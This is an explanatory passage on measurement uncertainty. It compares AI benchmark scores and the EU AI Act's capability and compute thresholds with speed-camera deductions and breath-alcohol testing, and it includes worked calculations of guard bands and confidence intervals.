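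Bjarnason and colleagues found that results still varied between runs when they set the model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters into its choice of each word, to zero. The variation remained because rounding and the grouping of requests still differ slightly from one run to the next. Two runs usually diverge within the first few percent of the text and then pursue different solutions. Changing the temperature also changed what was being measured. On one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4 percent at its recommended temperature and 20.4 percent at zero.

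The choice of questions adds to this. If a model answers each of N questions once and gets a share p of them right, the standard uncertainty of its generalized accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/N). For HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, a model with a score of 50 percent has an uncertainty of 4 points. The formula covers both kinds of chance at once. To separate them, let V_q be the part of p(1 − p) that arises because some questions are harder than others, and V_r the part that arises because the model's answer to the same question varies. With K runs,

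u² = (V_q + V_r/K)/N, where V_q + V_r = p(1 − p).

More runs reduce only the second part, the variance between runs. Repeated weighings likewise cannot remove a scale's systematic error. Wang finds that a simple theory fits results from many benchmarks well, and the theory implies that the two parts are about equal for a single model. For DeepSWE-preview, which scored 34.4 percent on 500 problems, equal parts would give a standard deviation between runs of 1.5 points, which is what Bjarnason and colleagues observed.

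Tests that use long tasks tend to include few of them, since each is expensive to write and run. The research group METR estimates the length of software task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's early 2026 estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few remained that could put an upper bound on its ability. A METR researcher told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate to 8 hours or to 20. METR was using new, harder tasks by November 2026, but any fixed set of tasks will have the same problem as models improve.

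Grading is a third source of error. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and found faults in 28 of its 89 tasks. Correcting the faults raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but barely changed their order. The longer version of *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that in 57 percent of the faulty tasks, the grading program enforced something the instructions did not ask for. One task, for example, failed any agent that altered a single byte of a database file, although the instructions did not say to leave the file alone. In 43 percent, a web page or software package the task relied on had changed since the task was released, so the same agent could pass one month and fail the next.

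Faults of this kind do not average out over repeated runs, so somebody has to find and correct them. They also limit how high a model can legitimately score. Lee reports that about 6.5 percent of the questions in MMLU contain errors, so a legitimate score cannot be much above 93 percent. Near that limit, the formula for u gives a small value because p(1 − p) is small, even though errors in the answer key matter more there.

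When a program can't check the answers, evaluators often use another AI model as the judge. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three models judge whether 141 responses to hazardous requests were safe. Disagreement between the judges over particular responses accounted for 44 percent of the variance, and the wording of the judges' instructions for less than 5 percent. A different statistical model raised the first figure to 87 percent, so the ranking of these two sources is more reliable than the percentages. An evaluator who uses a single judge can't measure this disagreement, and so reports an uncertainty interval that is too narrow.

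The largest differences in score come from the setup. When Buchanan and colleagues swapped the scaffold but kept the same model, accuracy fell by up to 29.9 points. More time per task closed the gap, so the slower scaffold had mostly been running out of time. Messing cites research in which changing only the prompt's formatting moved accuracy by up to 76 points. On MMLU, Messing calculates that the usual standard error is 57 percent smaller than one that also accounts for such choices. Adding questions makes the problem worse in one respect, because the reported interval narrows while the score still depends on an arbitrary choice of prompt.

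If a regulator's rule specifies the scaffold, the prompt and the time limit, differences between setups no longer count as uncertainty, just as a prescribed driving pattern removes driving style from an emissions test. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench did something similar in version 4.0. They ran each task with far more time, memory and processing power than it needed, and then set limits high enough not to affect the scores.

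### The scoring rule in the Joint Research Centre study

One of the outside studies that the Joint Research Centre released in 2025 contains a complete rule for turning test scores into a legal classification. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, start from the results of 33 models on four tests. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions with ten options in many subjects, MATH-level-5 has the hardest problems of a mathematics collection, and the other two are GPQA-diamond and HumanEval. They rescale each test so that all four have the same average and spread. Then they apply principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum along which the models differ most. If M, G, L and H are a model's scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, each entered as a fraction, the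 result is

Score = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25.

A score of zero is the average of the 33 models. The threshold in this example is 0.99, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The enforcement authority would choose the reference model, and Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend revising the tests and the threshold every six months. All four tests have since become too easy for leading models, but the same arithmetic would apply to harder tests.

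Suppose a provider reports 70 percent on MMLU-Pro, 45 percent on GPQA-diamond, 55 percent on MATH-level-5 and 90 percent on HumanEval. The score is 1.82 + 1.47 + 1.27 + 1.78 − 5.25 = 1.09, which is over the threshold. If the questions are a sample from a wider class and the model has answered each of them once, the uncertainty of each test result is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the fraction of correct answers and N is the number of questions. Multiplying this by the test's weight gives the test's contribution to the uncertainty of the score.

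| Test | Questions | Score | Uncertainty (points) | Weight | Contribution to u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 70% | 0.4 | 2.60 | 0.01 |
| GPQA-diamond | 198 | 45% | 3.5 | 3.27 | 0.12 |
| MATH-level-5 | 1,324 | 55% | 1.4 | 2.30 | 0.03 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 90% | 2.3 | 1.98 | 0.05 |

Independent contributions add as squares, so the standard uncertainty u is about 0.13. The score is 0.10 above the threshold, or 0.76 standard uncertainties, so the probability that the model is truly above the threshold is 78 percent. A guard band for a 5 percent risk is 1.645 × 0.13, or about 0.21. A regulator who wanted to be 95 percent sure before imposing duties would impose them only on scores above 1.20, while one who wanted to be 95 percent sure before exempting a provider would impose them on scores of 0.78 and above. Four of the 33 models fall between those values: Qwen2.5-72B at 1.11,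 GPT-4o itself, Mistral Large at 0.94 and GPT-4o mini at 0.80.

GPQA-diamond has the largest weight and the second-fewest questions, and it produces 80 percent of the variance. Increasing its 198 science questions to 2,000 of the same kind would lower u to 0.07. Doubling the size of MMLU-Pro would make no visible difference. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2025)* argues that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins, which in this case would mean adding the GPQA-diamond questions.

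Hobbhahn and colleagues specify one run of MMLU-Pro and the average of three runs for each of the other tests, all at temperature 1 and without worked examples in the prompt. They set no margin around the threshold and do not ask for an interval. In effect this is shared risk, but without the cap on uncertainty that OIML and UKAS attach to it. They also suggest skipping the later tests if a model does badly on the early ones. A score near the first cut-off, 65 percent on MMLU-Pro, is precise to within about half a point. A score near a later cut-off, 40 percent on GPQA-diamond, is much less precise, and GPT-4o's 43.9 percent on that test is only about one standard uncertainty above the cut-off.

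To test how the method copes with noise, they added random errors to the test scores, with standard deviations of 2.5, 5 and 10 points, and found that the ranking of the models changed little. They describe all these errors as large, but the smallest is about the size of ordinary sampling variation from a single run. An error of 2.5 points on each test, carried through the weights, gives an uncertainty of 0.13 in the final score, the same as in the worked example. At that level, the rank correlation they report implies that 9 of the 528 possible pairs of models changed places. That is a good result for a league table, but less reassuring for a threshold, because the pairs that swap are mostly neighbours in the ranking and the legal question concerns the neighbours of GPT-4o.

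Even rounding matters this close to the limit. GPT-4o defines the threshold of 0.99, but putting its four published scores into the published formula gives 0.98, because the printed weights have only three figures. A legal text would have to state the weights more precisely or say how to round.

The worst error in the study is of a different kind and comes from a limit on how much text a model could use. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that works through problems at length before it answers, kept reaching this limit before it submitted an answer. It scored −2.66, while DeepSeek-V3, from the same company, scored 1.83. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out the problem and describe their table as an illustration only. The error is more than thirty times u, and no guard band based on u would have caught it.

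### How the uncertainty depends on the comparison

The figure of 0.13 assumes a single run and an exact threshold. If half the variance comes from variation between runs, as in Wang's theory, averaging three runs of the smaller tests lowers u to about 0.11. Treating the threshold as exact is fair if the law states the number 0.99, as it states 80 mg/km. But under the AI Act, the criterion is whether a model matches or exceeds the most advanced ones, and GPT-4o's score is itself a noisy measurement. If the two models had answered different questions, the uncertainty of the difference between their scores would be about 0.15, even with the repeat runs.

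Two models tested on the same benchmark answer the same questions, which makes the difference between their scores much less uncertain. If the 198 questions in GPQA-diamond happen to be unusually hard, both models score lower and the difference hardly changes. In the same way, a scale that adds two grams to everything still gives the right difference between two bags of flour. For two typical models on HumanEval, Wang calculates that the standard error of the difference is 6 points without pairing the results by question and 4 points with pairing. Also averaging many answers to each question reduces it to between 1 and 2 points.

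A regulator using this method needs to know which questions each model got right, because it cannot work out from the totals alone how many questions both models got right. The regulator could publish GPT-4o's result on every question and require providers to submit their models' results in the same format.

Someone who cares only about these exact questions can ignore question sampling and count only the variation between runs. With the prescribed number of runs, u is then about 0.05. The table below compares the possibilities for the model that scored 1.09.

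| What the regulator wants to know | u, one run | u, prescribed runs | Probability of being over, prescribed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it above 0.99 on questions of this kind? | 0.13 | 0.11 | 82% |
| Is it better than GPT-4o, judged on different questions? | 0.18 | 0.15 | 75% |
| Is it better than GPT-4o, judged on the same questions? | 0.13 to 0.14 | 0.07 to 0.10 | 84 to 91% |
| Is it above 0.99 on these exact questions? | 0.09 | 0.05 | 97% |

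The higher values in the third row allow for some difference in which questions the two models find hard. If the law requires 95 percent confidence before imposing duties, this model has duties under the last definition and none under the others, even though the provider's test results are the same in every row. A provider who disputes the classification will argue for the first or second row, and an authority that wants to act will prefer the last, so the drafters need to choose a definition before a case arises.

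The small u in the last row also depends on the provider choosing honestly which runs to report. A provider that wanted to stay below the threshold could run the whole procedure ten times and file the lowest score, which would on average be about 0.08 below the true value. A true value of 1.05 would then be reported as about 0.97. Companies have also selected results to get higher scores. Messing cites evidence that Meta tested 27 private versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and published only the best result. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators keep full logs, label the purpose of each run and agree the experimental plan before collecting data. An inspector with access to those records could at least count the runs.

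### AI scores and the assumptions of metrology

A probability of conformity makes sense only for a single property with a true value, and it is doubtful that general capability is such a property. In the Joint Research Centre study, the weighted sum accounts for 69 percent of the variation among the 33 models and a second, independent combination of the tests accounts for another 18 percent, so models evidently differ in capability in more than one way.

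The ranking of GPT-4o and Mistral Large depends on how their test scores are combined. GPT-4o did better on three of the four tests, and Mistral Large did better on MATH-level-5, by 55.6 percent to 47.6. GPT-4o is slightly ahead under both the weighted sum and a simple average, but Mistral Large leads by 61.2 to 61.0 under the geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A companion paper, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), considers arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means for the related task of deciding which models count as general-purpose. It prescribes none of them and argues that the choice has to depend on context.

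Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the numbers on a measurement scale are meaningful only if they represent a consistent order among things in the world, such as "at least as heavy as". One AI model may be ahead of another on some tasks and behind on others, so a single order of capability might not exist. Even where one does, the scale may be only ordinal, so that a leaderboard can show that one model is better than another but not by how much. Training time and energy use, by contrast, have a true zero, which allows statements such as "twice as much". On the Joint Research Centre's scale, zero is the average of the 33 models that happened to be available, so a model that scores 2 is not twice as capable as one that scores 1.

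This objection is much stronger against a fixed margin than against guard bands. Stretching or squeezing the scale moves the threshold and the model's true score together, so a 78 percent probability that the model is over the threshold stays at 78 percent. But a regulator who found that a margin of 0.21 worked well near a threshold of 0.99 would have no reason to use it again at a threshold of 3, or on a new set of tests. Adding up scores from different tests also requires scores that do more than rank models, as the reversal between GPT-4o and Mistral Large shows.

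Perrier also distinguishes an instrument's indication, such as a raw benchmark score, from the measurement outcome, which is the capability inferred from it using a statistical model. A shop scale also requires an inference, from the stretch of a spring to the weight of a bag, but a century of physics supports it. The inference from 198 science questions to "high-impact capabilities" relies on a correlation among models that existed in early 2025. Developers can weaken that correlation by training their models to do well on the tests, even if the formula stays the same.

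Measurement normally relies on the property staying roughly constant while it is measured. A laboratory can test a bottle of waste water a second time, but a provider may update or fine-tune a model between two tests. NAAIMES warns that different hosting companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one has compressed it to save money. An evaluator who tests through a hosting company therefore needs to record the company and the version of the model it supplied.

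Some of the choices are value judgments. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, examine another part of the AI Act, which requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems but does not define it. They point out that a program that never detects melanoma could be right almost every time, since the disease is rare, and they conclude that choosing a metric means deciding which errors matter most. The weights in the Joint Research Centre's rule raise the same issue. They are nearly equal because of how 33 models happened to differ, not because anyone judged skill in chemistry to be about as dangerous as skill in programming. Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version in which the authority could set the weights by importance.

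The law could avoid several of these problems by defining the quantity as whatever a prescribed procedure produces, as it does for exhaust emissions. The quantity would then be precisely defined, and u would be easy to calculate. But the procedure's defects would become part of the definition. If the procedure included the text limit that DeepSeek-R1 kept exceeding, −2.66 would be a correct measurement of that model, and the provider would be entitled to rely on it.

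## Speed cameras: a fixed deduction from every reading

A car's speed is easier to measure than a model's capability because it has a definite value at any moment and a laboratory can check a camera against a more accurate instrument. Police in several countries rely on such checks when they subtract a fixed amount from every reading instead of working out the uncertainty of each one. This is guarded rejection, with a guard band equal to the largest error the rules allow. The deduction protects drivers only if the camera stays within that error at the roadside.

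### Keeping a camera within its permissible error

OIML's *Traffic speed meters* (2025), the current edition of the model regulation R 91, covers devices whose readings may serve as evidence in court. It sets a maximum permissible error of 3 km/h in either direction at speeds up to 100 km/h, and 3 percent above that. Devices that work from a moving police car fall into two classes. Class A devices must meet the same limits, but class B devices may be wrong by up to 7 km/h or 7 percent, so a country that uses them needs a larger deduction.

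For type approval, a laboratory tests at least one unit in real traffic and under heat, cold, vibration and electrical interference. It also reviews the manual, because an operator who follows the instructions must get readings within the permissible error. Each camera must then meet the same permissible error at its first and all later verifications. Each country sets its own limit for spot checks on cameras already in service.

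An automatic camera must also run a self-check at least once a day, and it must stop measuring if the check fails or if the temperature or supply voltage leaves the approved range. OIML allows faults that prevent a result, but not faults that produce a wrong one.

Some errors are far too large for a deduction to cover. OIML gives the example of a device that times vehicles between two pressure-sensitive strips. If the front wheel of a light motorcycle jumps over the first strip, the rear wheel triggers that strip and the front wheel triggers the second. If the strips are 3 metres apart and the wheels 1.2 metres apart, the motorcycle travels only 1.8 metres between the two signals, so at 50 km/h the device shows 83 km/h. Subtracting 3 km/h would still leave the reading 30 km/h too high. The device therefore needs some redundancy, such as a third strip, to detect the failure and discard the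 reading.

The previous edition, OIML's *Radar equipment for the measurement of the speed of vehicles* (1990), applied only to radar. In the laboratory, a radar's error had to be below 1 km/h at speeds up to 100 km/h and below 1 percent at higher speeds. Testers then took 500 readings in traffic, none of which could be more than 3 km/h or 3 percent too high. A single reading could be too low by any amount, as long as the average error stayed within 1 km/h. The 2025 edition also covers laser devices, road sensors, image-based systems and cameras that measure average speed over a stretch of road. It keeps the 1 km/h limit for laboratory tests of a single influence, but its 3 km/h limit applies to readings that are too low as well as too high, in both type approval and verification. It lets each country decide the speed at which police act.

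### Deductions in Germany and France

Germany's national metrology institute, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), tests new speed camera designs at two reference sites on public roads. It refuses approval if even one reading among thousands falls outside the permissible error (PTB, 2016). The authorities later deduct the same permissible error from every reading: 3 km/h at speeds up to 100 km/h, and 3 percent at higher speeds. PTB's *Verkehrs-Kontrollsysteme (stationär, transportabel)* (2024), which contains the requirements for video-based systems, rounds the 3 percent up to the next whole number.

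Suppose a camera reads 124 km/h where the limit is 100. Three percent of 124 is 3.72, which the authority rounds to 4, so it charges the driver with going 120 km/h. The penalty is then for exceeding the limit by 20 km/h instead of 24. A guard band alone would only determine whether the driver is penalized, whereas the deduction can also reduce the penalty for someone who was clearly speeding.

France deducts more. The official allowance for a fixed camera is 5 km/h at speeds below 100 km/h and 5 percent at higher speeds. For a device in a moving car, it is 10 km/h and 10 percent over the same ranges. On a road with an 80 km/h limit, a fixed camera's reading of 88 becomes 83, and the driver is 3 km/h over. The same reading from a moving police car becomes 78, and there is no offence.

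Even the German deduction is large compared with the scatter of a good camera. In one of PTB's tests, a camera and a reference instrument measured the speeds of 5,136 vehicles at the same time, and the differences between their readings had a standard deviation of 0.30 km/h. The camera read 0.5 km/h too low on average because it drops the decimals, and no difference came near the 3 km/h limit. A guard band for a 5 percent risk would be about 0.5 km/h wide. With the actual deduction and the dropped decimals, the speed counted against a driver is on average 3.5 km/h below the true speed.

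PTB puts the probability of an error that reaches the limit at about 1 in 10^16, assuming that errors follow a normal distribution far beyond the range of the data. Without that assumption, 5,136 readings with no large error show only, with 95 percent confidence, that such errors occur less than once in 1,700 readings. Failures like the motorcycle's do not follow the normal distribution. The case for the deduction therefore depends more on the approval tests, repeated verification and self-checks than on the scatter in one camera's readings.

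### Deduction and discretion

Police may also ignore small offences for reasons unrelated to measurement. Polizei Hessen's *Verkehrsüberwachung durch örtliche Ordnungsbehörden und Polizeibehörden* (2025), a decree on traffic enforcement in the state of Hesse, treats this separately from the deduction. Officials may use only verified cameras and must follow the PTB-approved manual. They first deduct the permissible error. If the driver is still less than 5 km/h over the limit, they should treat the offence as insignificant and not pursue it, except in traffic-calmed streets.

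With a limit of 100 km/h, a reading of 104 becomes 100, so there is no offence. A reading of 107 becomes 103, which is an offence that the authority normally does not pursue. A reading of 109 becomes 105, which the authority does pursue.

The British threshold of "10 percent plus 2 mph" is discretion of this kind. National police guidance suggests acting from 35 mph on a 30 mph road and from 79 mph on a 70 mph road. A driver at 33 on the 30 mph road has still committed an offence, and the police may prosecute. If the camera reads 36, the police allege 36, with nothing subtracted. Because the threshold is a choice about whom to prosecute, a force could lower it without changing the law or the cameras. To halve their deduction, German authorities would need cameras with a smaller permissible error, or would have to accept that some drivers might be fined for a speed they never reached.

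### When a driver disputes the reading

German courts treat measurement with a verified, properly used camera as a "standardised measurement procedure". The Federal Court of Justice developed this concept in the 1990s for methods whose conditions and steps are so firmly fixed that the same circumstances should give the same result. A trial court then has to state only which procedure the police used and how much they deducted, and it does not need an expert unless there are concrete signs of an error. This saves a lot of work in cases like the one before the Verfassungsgerichtshof NRW (2025), the constitutional court of North Rhine-Westphalia, in which a driver had to pay 70 euros for going 23 km/h too fast after the deduction. But drivers need the measurement data to look for signs of an error.

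The German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2020) examined how drivers might obtain a camera's raw data, the individual measurements from which it calculates speed. Most higher regional courts had refused access to data outside the case file. In November 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court held that a fair trial can require the authority to hand over data it holds if the data are recognisably relevant to the defence.

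PTB's *Der Erkenntniswert von Statistikdatei, gesamter Messreihe und Annullationsrate in der amtlichen Geschwindigkeitsüberwachung* responds to that condition. It argues that neither the other readings from the same session nor the number of cancelled measurements can help anyone check a particular reading. This is convincing for random errors but less so for a camera that an officer has set up at the wrong angle, since the same mistake could affect every car that day.

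Some cameras store no raw data. In 2019, Saarland's constitutional court, the Verfassungsgerichtshof des Saarlandes, sided with a driver over such a camera. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court, declined to hear a similar complaint because the driver had not sufficiently substantiated the alleged violation of the right to a fair trial. Drivers can demand relevant data that exist, but they have not won a general right to have cameras record such data.

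Partial data can also mislead. A laser scanner measures a car's distance several hundred times and fits a straight line through the points, and the slope of the line is the speed. Some devices store only the first and last points, from which drivers have calculated a speed of their own. PTB's *Wie verlässlich ist der nachträgliche Schätzwert („Plausibilisierung“) bei der amtlichen Geschwindigkeitsüberwachung?* (2018) shows that with N points this estimate scatters more widely than the official reading by a factor of

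F = √(N(N + 1) / (6(N − 1))).

F is 8.2 for 400 points. With realistic settings, a properly working camera's two-point estimate differs from the official reading by more than the permissible error about once in 710 measurements.

PTB, which approves the cameras, sees little use in storing all the points, because recalculating the line would only confirm the camera's arithmetic. But OIML also lists errors caused by the beam moving from one part of the car to another during the measurement. A complete record would probably show a sudden jump of this kind. PTB refers drivers who still have doubts to an official inspection of the device, which can reveal a faulty camera but probably not a jump that happened once.

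### The 30 percent margin for training compute

The closest equivalent to a speed tolerance in AI regulation concerns training compute, which the EU's AI Act uses to presume that a model has high-impact capabilities. In paragraph 123 of its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission lets providers estimate compute by any method if, in their best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. They must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty.

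The 30 percent margin is an accuracy requirement, and nobody deducts it from the estimate. If a provider reports 9×10^24 operations, the true total can be anywhere from 6.3×10^24 to 11.7×10^24, on either side of the 10^25 threshold. Under paragraph 31, the provider compares its estimate with the threshold. At 9×10^24 it does not have to notify the Commission, though it must keep monitoring its use of compute. At 1.1×10^25 it must notify, although the true total could be as low as 7.7×10^24. The rule is therefore shared risk with a cap on uncertainty. If the Commission deducted 30 percent, as German police deduct 3 km/h, the duty to notify would begin at a reported 1.43×10^25.

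The guidelines favour neither side on paper, but the uncertainty benefits the provider that reports 9×10^24. If 30 percent is an expanded uncertainty, so that u is 15 percent, the true total has a 23 percent chance of being over the threshold. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, the Commission would have to require notification from about 8×10^24.

Two other parts of paragraph 31 limit this advantage. A provider may have to notify before training is complete if it can foresee that crossing the threshold is "reasonably likely", though it is unclear whether a 23 percent chance would count. The margin also does not protect a provider that later learns the true figure. If its records show 1.1×10^25, it has to notify, even though its forecast of 9×10^24 was accurate to within 30 percent.

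A more important advantage is that providers do the measuring themselves. The first of the two methods in the guidelines multiplies the number of processors by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. With 10,000 processors running for 26 days, a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and a share of 40 percent, the total is 9×10^24 operations. If the share turned out to be 45 percent over the same 26 days, the total would be 1.01×10^25.

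The second method uses the formula

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the adjustments. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens also comes to 9×10^24.

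*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), another of the outside studies for the Joint Research Centre, compares the two methods. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8×10^25 and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06×10^25, about 6 percent more. But across 23 estimates, the processor method and the formula differed by an average factor of 1.4. Suppose one gives 9×10^24 and the other 12.6×10^24. A provider that wants to avoid the extra duties will be tempted to report the lower figure, though the higher one makes it hard to claim that the lower is accurate to within 30 percent. Erben and colleagues recommend reporting the harmonic mean of the two, here 10.5×10^24, so that the provider can't choose between methods.

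### Compute compared with capability scores

A fixed deduction could work for compute because tests can bound the measurement error. A regulator could count every operation in a small training run, compare each method's estimate with that count and set a permissible error. An inspector could then check a provider's processor records against the formula. A margin of 30 percent also means the same thing for a small model and a large one.

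A percentage deduction cannot settle which operations belong in the total, so the total would still need a careful definition. For example, the European Commission counts the operations that produce non-public synthetic data for training, including samples that the provider discards, but not the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate.

Providers could also exploit a deduction more easily than drivers can, because providers estimate their own totals, while drivers do not operate the camera. If the duty to notify began at a reported 1.43×10^25 operations, a provider could use almost 1.86×10^25, underestimate the total by as much as the margin allows and report a figure just below the notification level. The Commission could avoid this double allowance by keeping the current rule and, if it wants to exempt more providers, raising the threshold.

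Nobody has established how large the error in a capability score can be, because there is no reference model that would let a laboratory repeat what PTB did with 5,136 cars. A deduction of a few points might cover the chance variation between runs, but not the effect of a poor scaffold or of a text limit like the one DeepSeek-R1 kept exceeding. Such errors are more like the motorcycle's 83 km/h, and evaluators need to detect them and discard the result. The European Commission expects outside evaluators' methods to be inconsistent at first and says its AI Office will work on a common approach if necessary.

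A deduction may also push an AI capability score in the wrong direction. Many handheld laser devices read slightly low when they point at a car from an angle, because they measure only the part of its speed along the beam. At 10 degrees, a car doing 100 km/h gives a reading of about 98.5. Subtracting another 3 km/h favours the driver again, but the two together come to only about 4.5 km/h. Poor elicitation also makes a model's score too low, by an unknown and possibly large amount. Subtracting an allowance from that score would make a dangerous model even more likely to stay below the threshold.

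## Breath alcohol: margins, repeat samples and laws that make the reading the offence

A speed camera usually measures a passing car only once, but the police can ask a driver to blow into an instrument twice. The second sample checks the first, and using both reduces random error, though it doesn't correct an instrument that always reads too high. Legal systems differ on how much of the remaining doubt should count in the driver's favour. Some prosecutors bring charges only when the reading exceeds the limit by a margin. Some courts have insisted that the prosecution state the uncertainty, and a few legislatures have tried to make it legally irrelevant.

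### How the police take a reading

Police mostly use handheld roadside devices to screen drivers. The reading used in court normally comes from a larger instrument at a police station. *Reflections on variability in the blood–breath ratio of ethanol* (Jones and Cowan, 2020) describes the usual precautions. The driver takes nothing by mouth for at least 15 minutes before the test, so that any alcohol left in the mouth can disappear. The instrument analyses air with a known alcohol concentration before the test, after it or both, and the result must be close to the known value. The driver breathes out steadily, often for at least six seconds, because the air from deep in the lungs arrives last, and gives a second sample 2 to 10 minutes later.

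The two readings should roughly agree. If they do not, one of them may be wrong, for example because of alcohol in the mouth. Instruments have an alarm for mouth alcohol, but *The Right to Challenge the Accuracy of Breath Test Results* (Clark, 2013) cites laboratory tests in which a common American model, the Datamaster, detected it only 52 percent of the time. In a 1998 British case in the legal database Casemine, the readings were 43 and 33 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath, a difference of 30.3 percent of the lower reading. The officer referred to a table for such differences in the police guidance forms.

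An agreement check also needs a rule for what happens when it fails. According to *Road Traffic*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, an officer who reasonably believes that a reading is unreliable may demand blood or urine. In a 2001 case published by The National Archives, the officer let the driver choose between giving one of those samples and giving two more breath samples. The driver chose breath, and the prosecution relied on the lower of the new readings. The driver then appealed, arguing that the officer had no power to offer a second breath test.

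Jurisdictions have different rules for turning readings that agree into a single number. Under Britain's *Road Traffic Act 1988*, the police use the lower reading and disregard the other. Washington State uses the mean. Minnesota analyses each of the two breaths twice and charges the driver on the lowest of the four results. The mean is the better estimate, since the lower of two readings is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the true value. Using the lower one gives the driver a small allowance without a separate calculation.

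Many authorities also drop the third decimal, so a reading of 0.087 becomes 0.08. American states usually set the limit at 0.08 grams of alcohol per 210 litres of breath. Where the offence begins at exactly 0.08, dropping the decimal doesn't change the outcome, because 0.087 and 0.08 are both offences and 0.079 is lawful either way. It helps the driver only where the offence requires a reading above 0.08, or where the alternative is rounding to the nearest hundredth, which would turn 0.076 into 0.08.

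### Instrument, breath and body

Minnesota analyses each breath twice, which helps to separate variation between breaths from variation in the instrument. In a case that Clark describes, the first breath gave 0.131 and 0.132, and the second gave 0.119 and 0.121. Analyses of the same breath differed by at most 0.002, while the two breaths differed by about 0.012, so most of the scatter came from the breath samples and little from the instrument.

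The way a driver breathes affects the reading. Hyperventilating beforehand lowers it, and holding the breath raises it. A longer exhalation also raises it, so a driver who stops at the six-second minimum has an advantage over one who blows for eleven seconds. Temperature also affects the reading, because the solubility of alcohol changes by about 6.5 percent per degree.

The instrument's most serious errors are systematic. Washington State accepted instruments that read up to 5 percent too high or too low. If an instrument reads b percent too high and shows Y, the corrected value is

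Y / (1 + b/100).

With b = 5, a reading of 0.083 becomes 0.079, so both of a driver's readings can be over the limit even though the best estimate is below it. Much larger errors have occurred. In 2010, District of Columbia officials admitted that badly calibrated instruments had been reading about 20 percent too high, affecting hundreds of convictions.

The ratio of blood alcohol to breath alcohol varies between people, which adds a third kind of doubt if the aim is to find the concentration in the blood, the measure researchers have linked most closely to impaired driving. The American limit is based on the assumption that blood contains 2,100 times as much alcohol as the same volume of breath, so that 210 litres of breath hold as much as 100 millilitres of blood. Jones and Cowan analysed results from 100 volunteers and found an average ratio of 2,382, with a standard deviation of 119 and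 a range from 2,125 to 2,765. If all of them had exactly 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, their breath would contain between 28.9 and 37.6 micrograms per 100 millilitres, a range that includes the limit of 35 in England and Wales.

The American ratio would have favoured every one of these volunteers, but they took the test after they had finished absorbing the alcohol. A person's actual ratio tends to be lower soon after drinking, when a breath test can overstate the alcohol concentration in blood from a vein.

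Britain's limit assumes a ratio of 2,300. The UK government's *Enforcement Procedures against Drink Drivers and Other Offenders* (2012) cites research in which about a quarter of drink-drivers had a lower ratio and so did worse with a breath test than they would have with a blood test. The mean and standard deviation for the 100 volunteers imply nearly the same share. British law deals with this by setting separate limits for breath, blood and urine, so a driver over the breath limit cannot defend the case by showing that a blood test would have come out lower. The ratio therefore adds no uncertainty to the verdict, but it still affects how well the verdict matches the driver's impairment.

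The meaning of a breath reading depends on what the test is defined to measure. The State Appellate Defender Office's *Can Michigan Ever Derive a Valid Uncertainty Budget for Breath Testing?* (2014), by the defence lawyer Barone, explains that American states differ on whether the measurand (the quantity to be measured) is the alcohol in the air at the end of a breath, in the air deep in the lungs, or in the blood. Michigan uses the air deep in the lungs, and Barone objects that the state police had not addressed this in their account of uncertainty. The objection is sound, but a correction might not help drivers. Breath cools from about 37 to 34.5 degrees as it leaves the body, and Jones and Cowan calculate that cooling alone would lower its alcohol content by about 16 percent. A reading of 0.080 at the mouth would then correspond to roughly 0.096 in the lungs.

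### The 99 percent interval

Washington State Patrol's *Computing Confidence Intervals in Breath Alcohol Analysis*, from 1999, gives a simple method for the random part of the error. Its author compared a large number of paired readings and found that the scatter grows with the concentration. For a concentration x, the standard deviation of one reading is

σ = 0.0305x + 0.0026.

Suppose a driver's two samples give 0.12 and 0.14. The mean is 0.130, so σ is 0.0066. The mean of two readings has a standard deviation of σ/√2, and 99 percent of a normal distribution lies within 2.576 standard deviations of its centre. The interval is therefore

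0.130 ± 2.576 × 0.0066/√2 = 0.130 ± 0.012,

or 0.118 to 0.142.

A court only needs to know whether the driver was over the limit, so the upper end of the interval is irrelevant. For a one-sided confidence of 99 percent, the multiplier falls to 2.326. The lowest mean that gives this much confidence of exceeding 0.08 is the solution of

x − 2.326 × (0.0305x + 0.0026)/√2 = 0.08.

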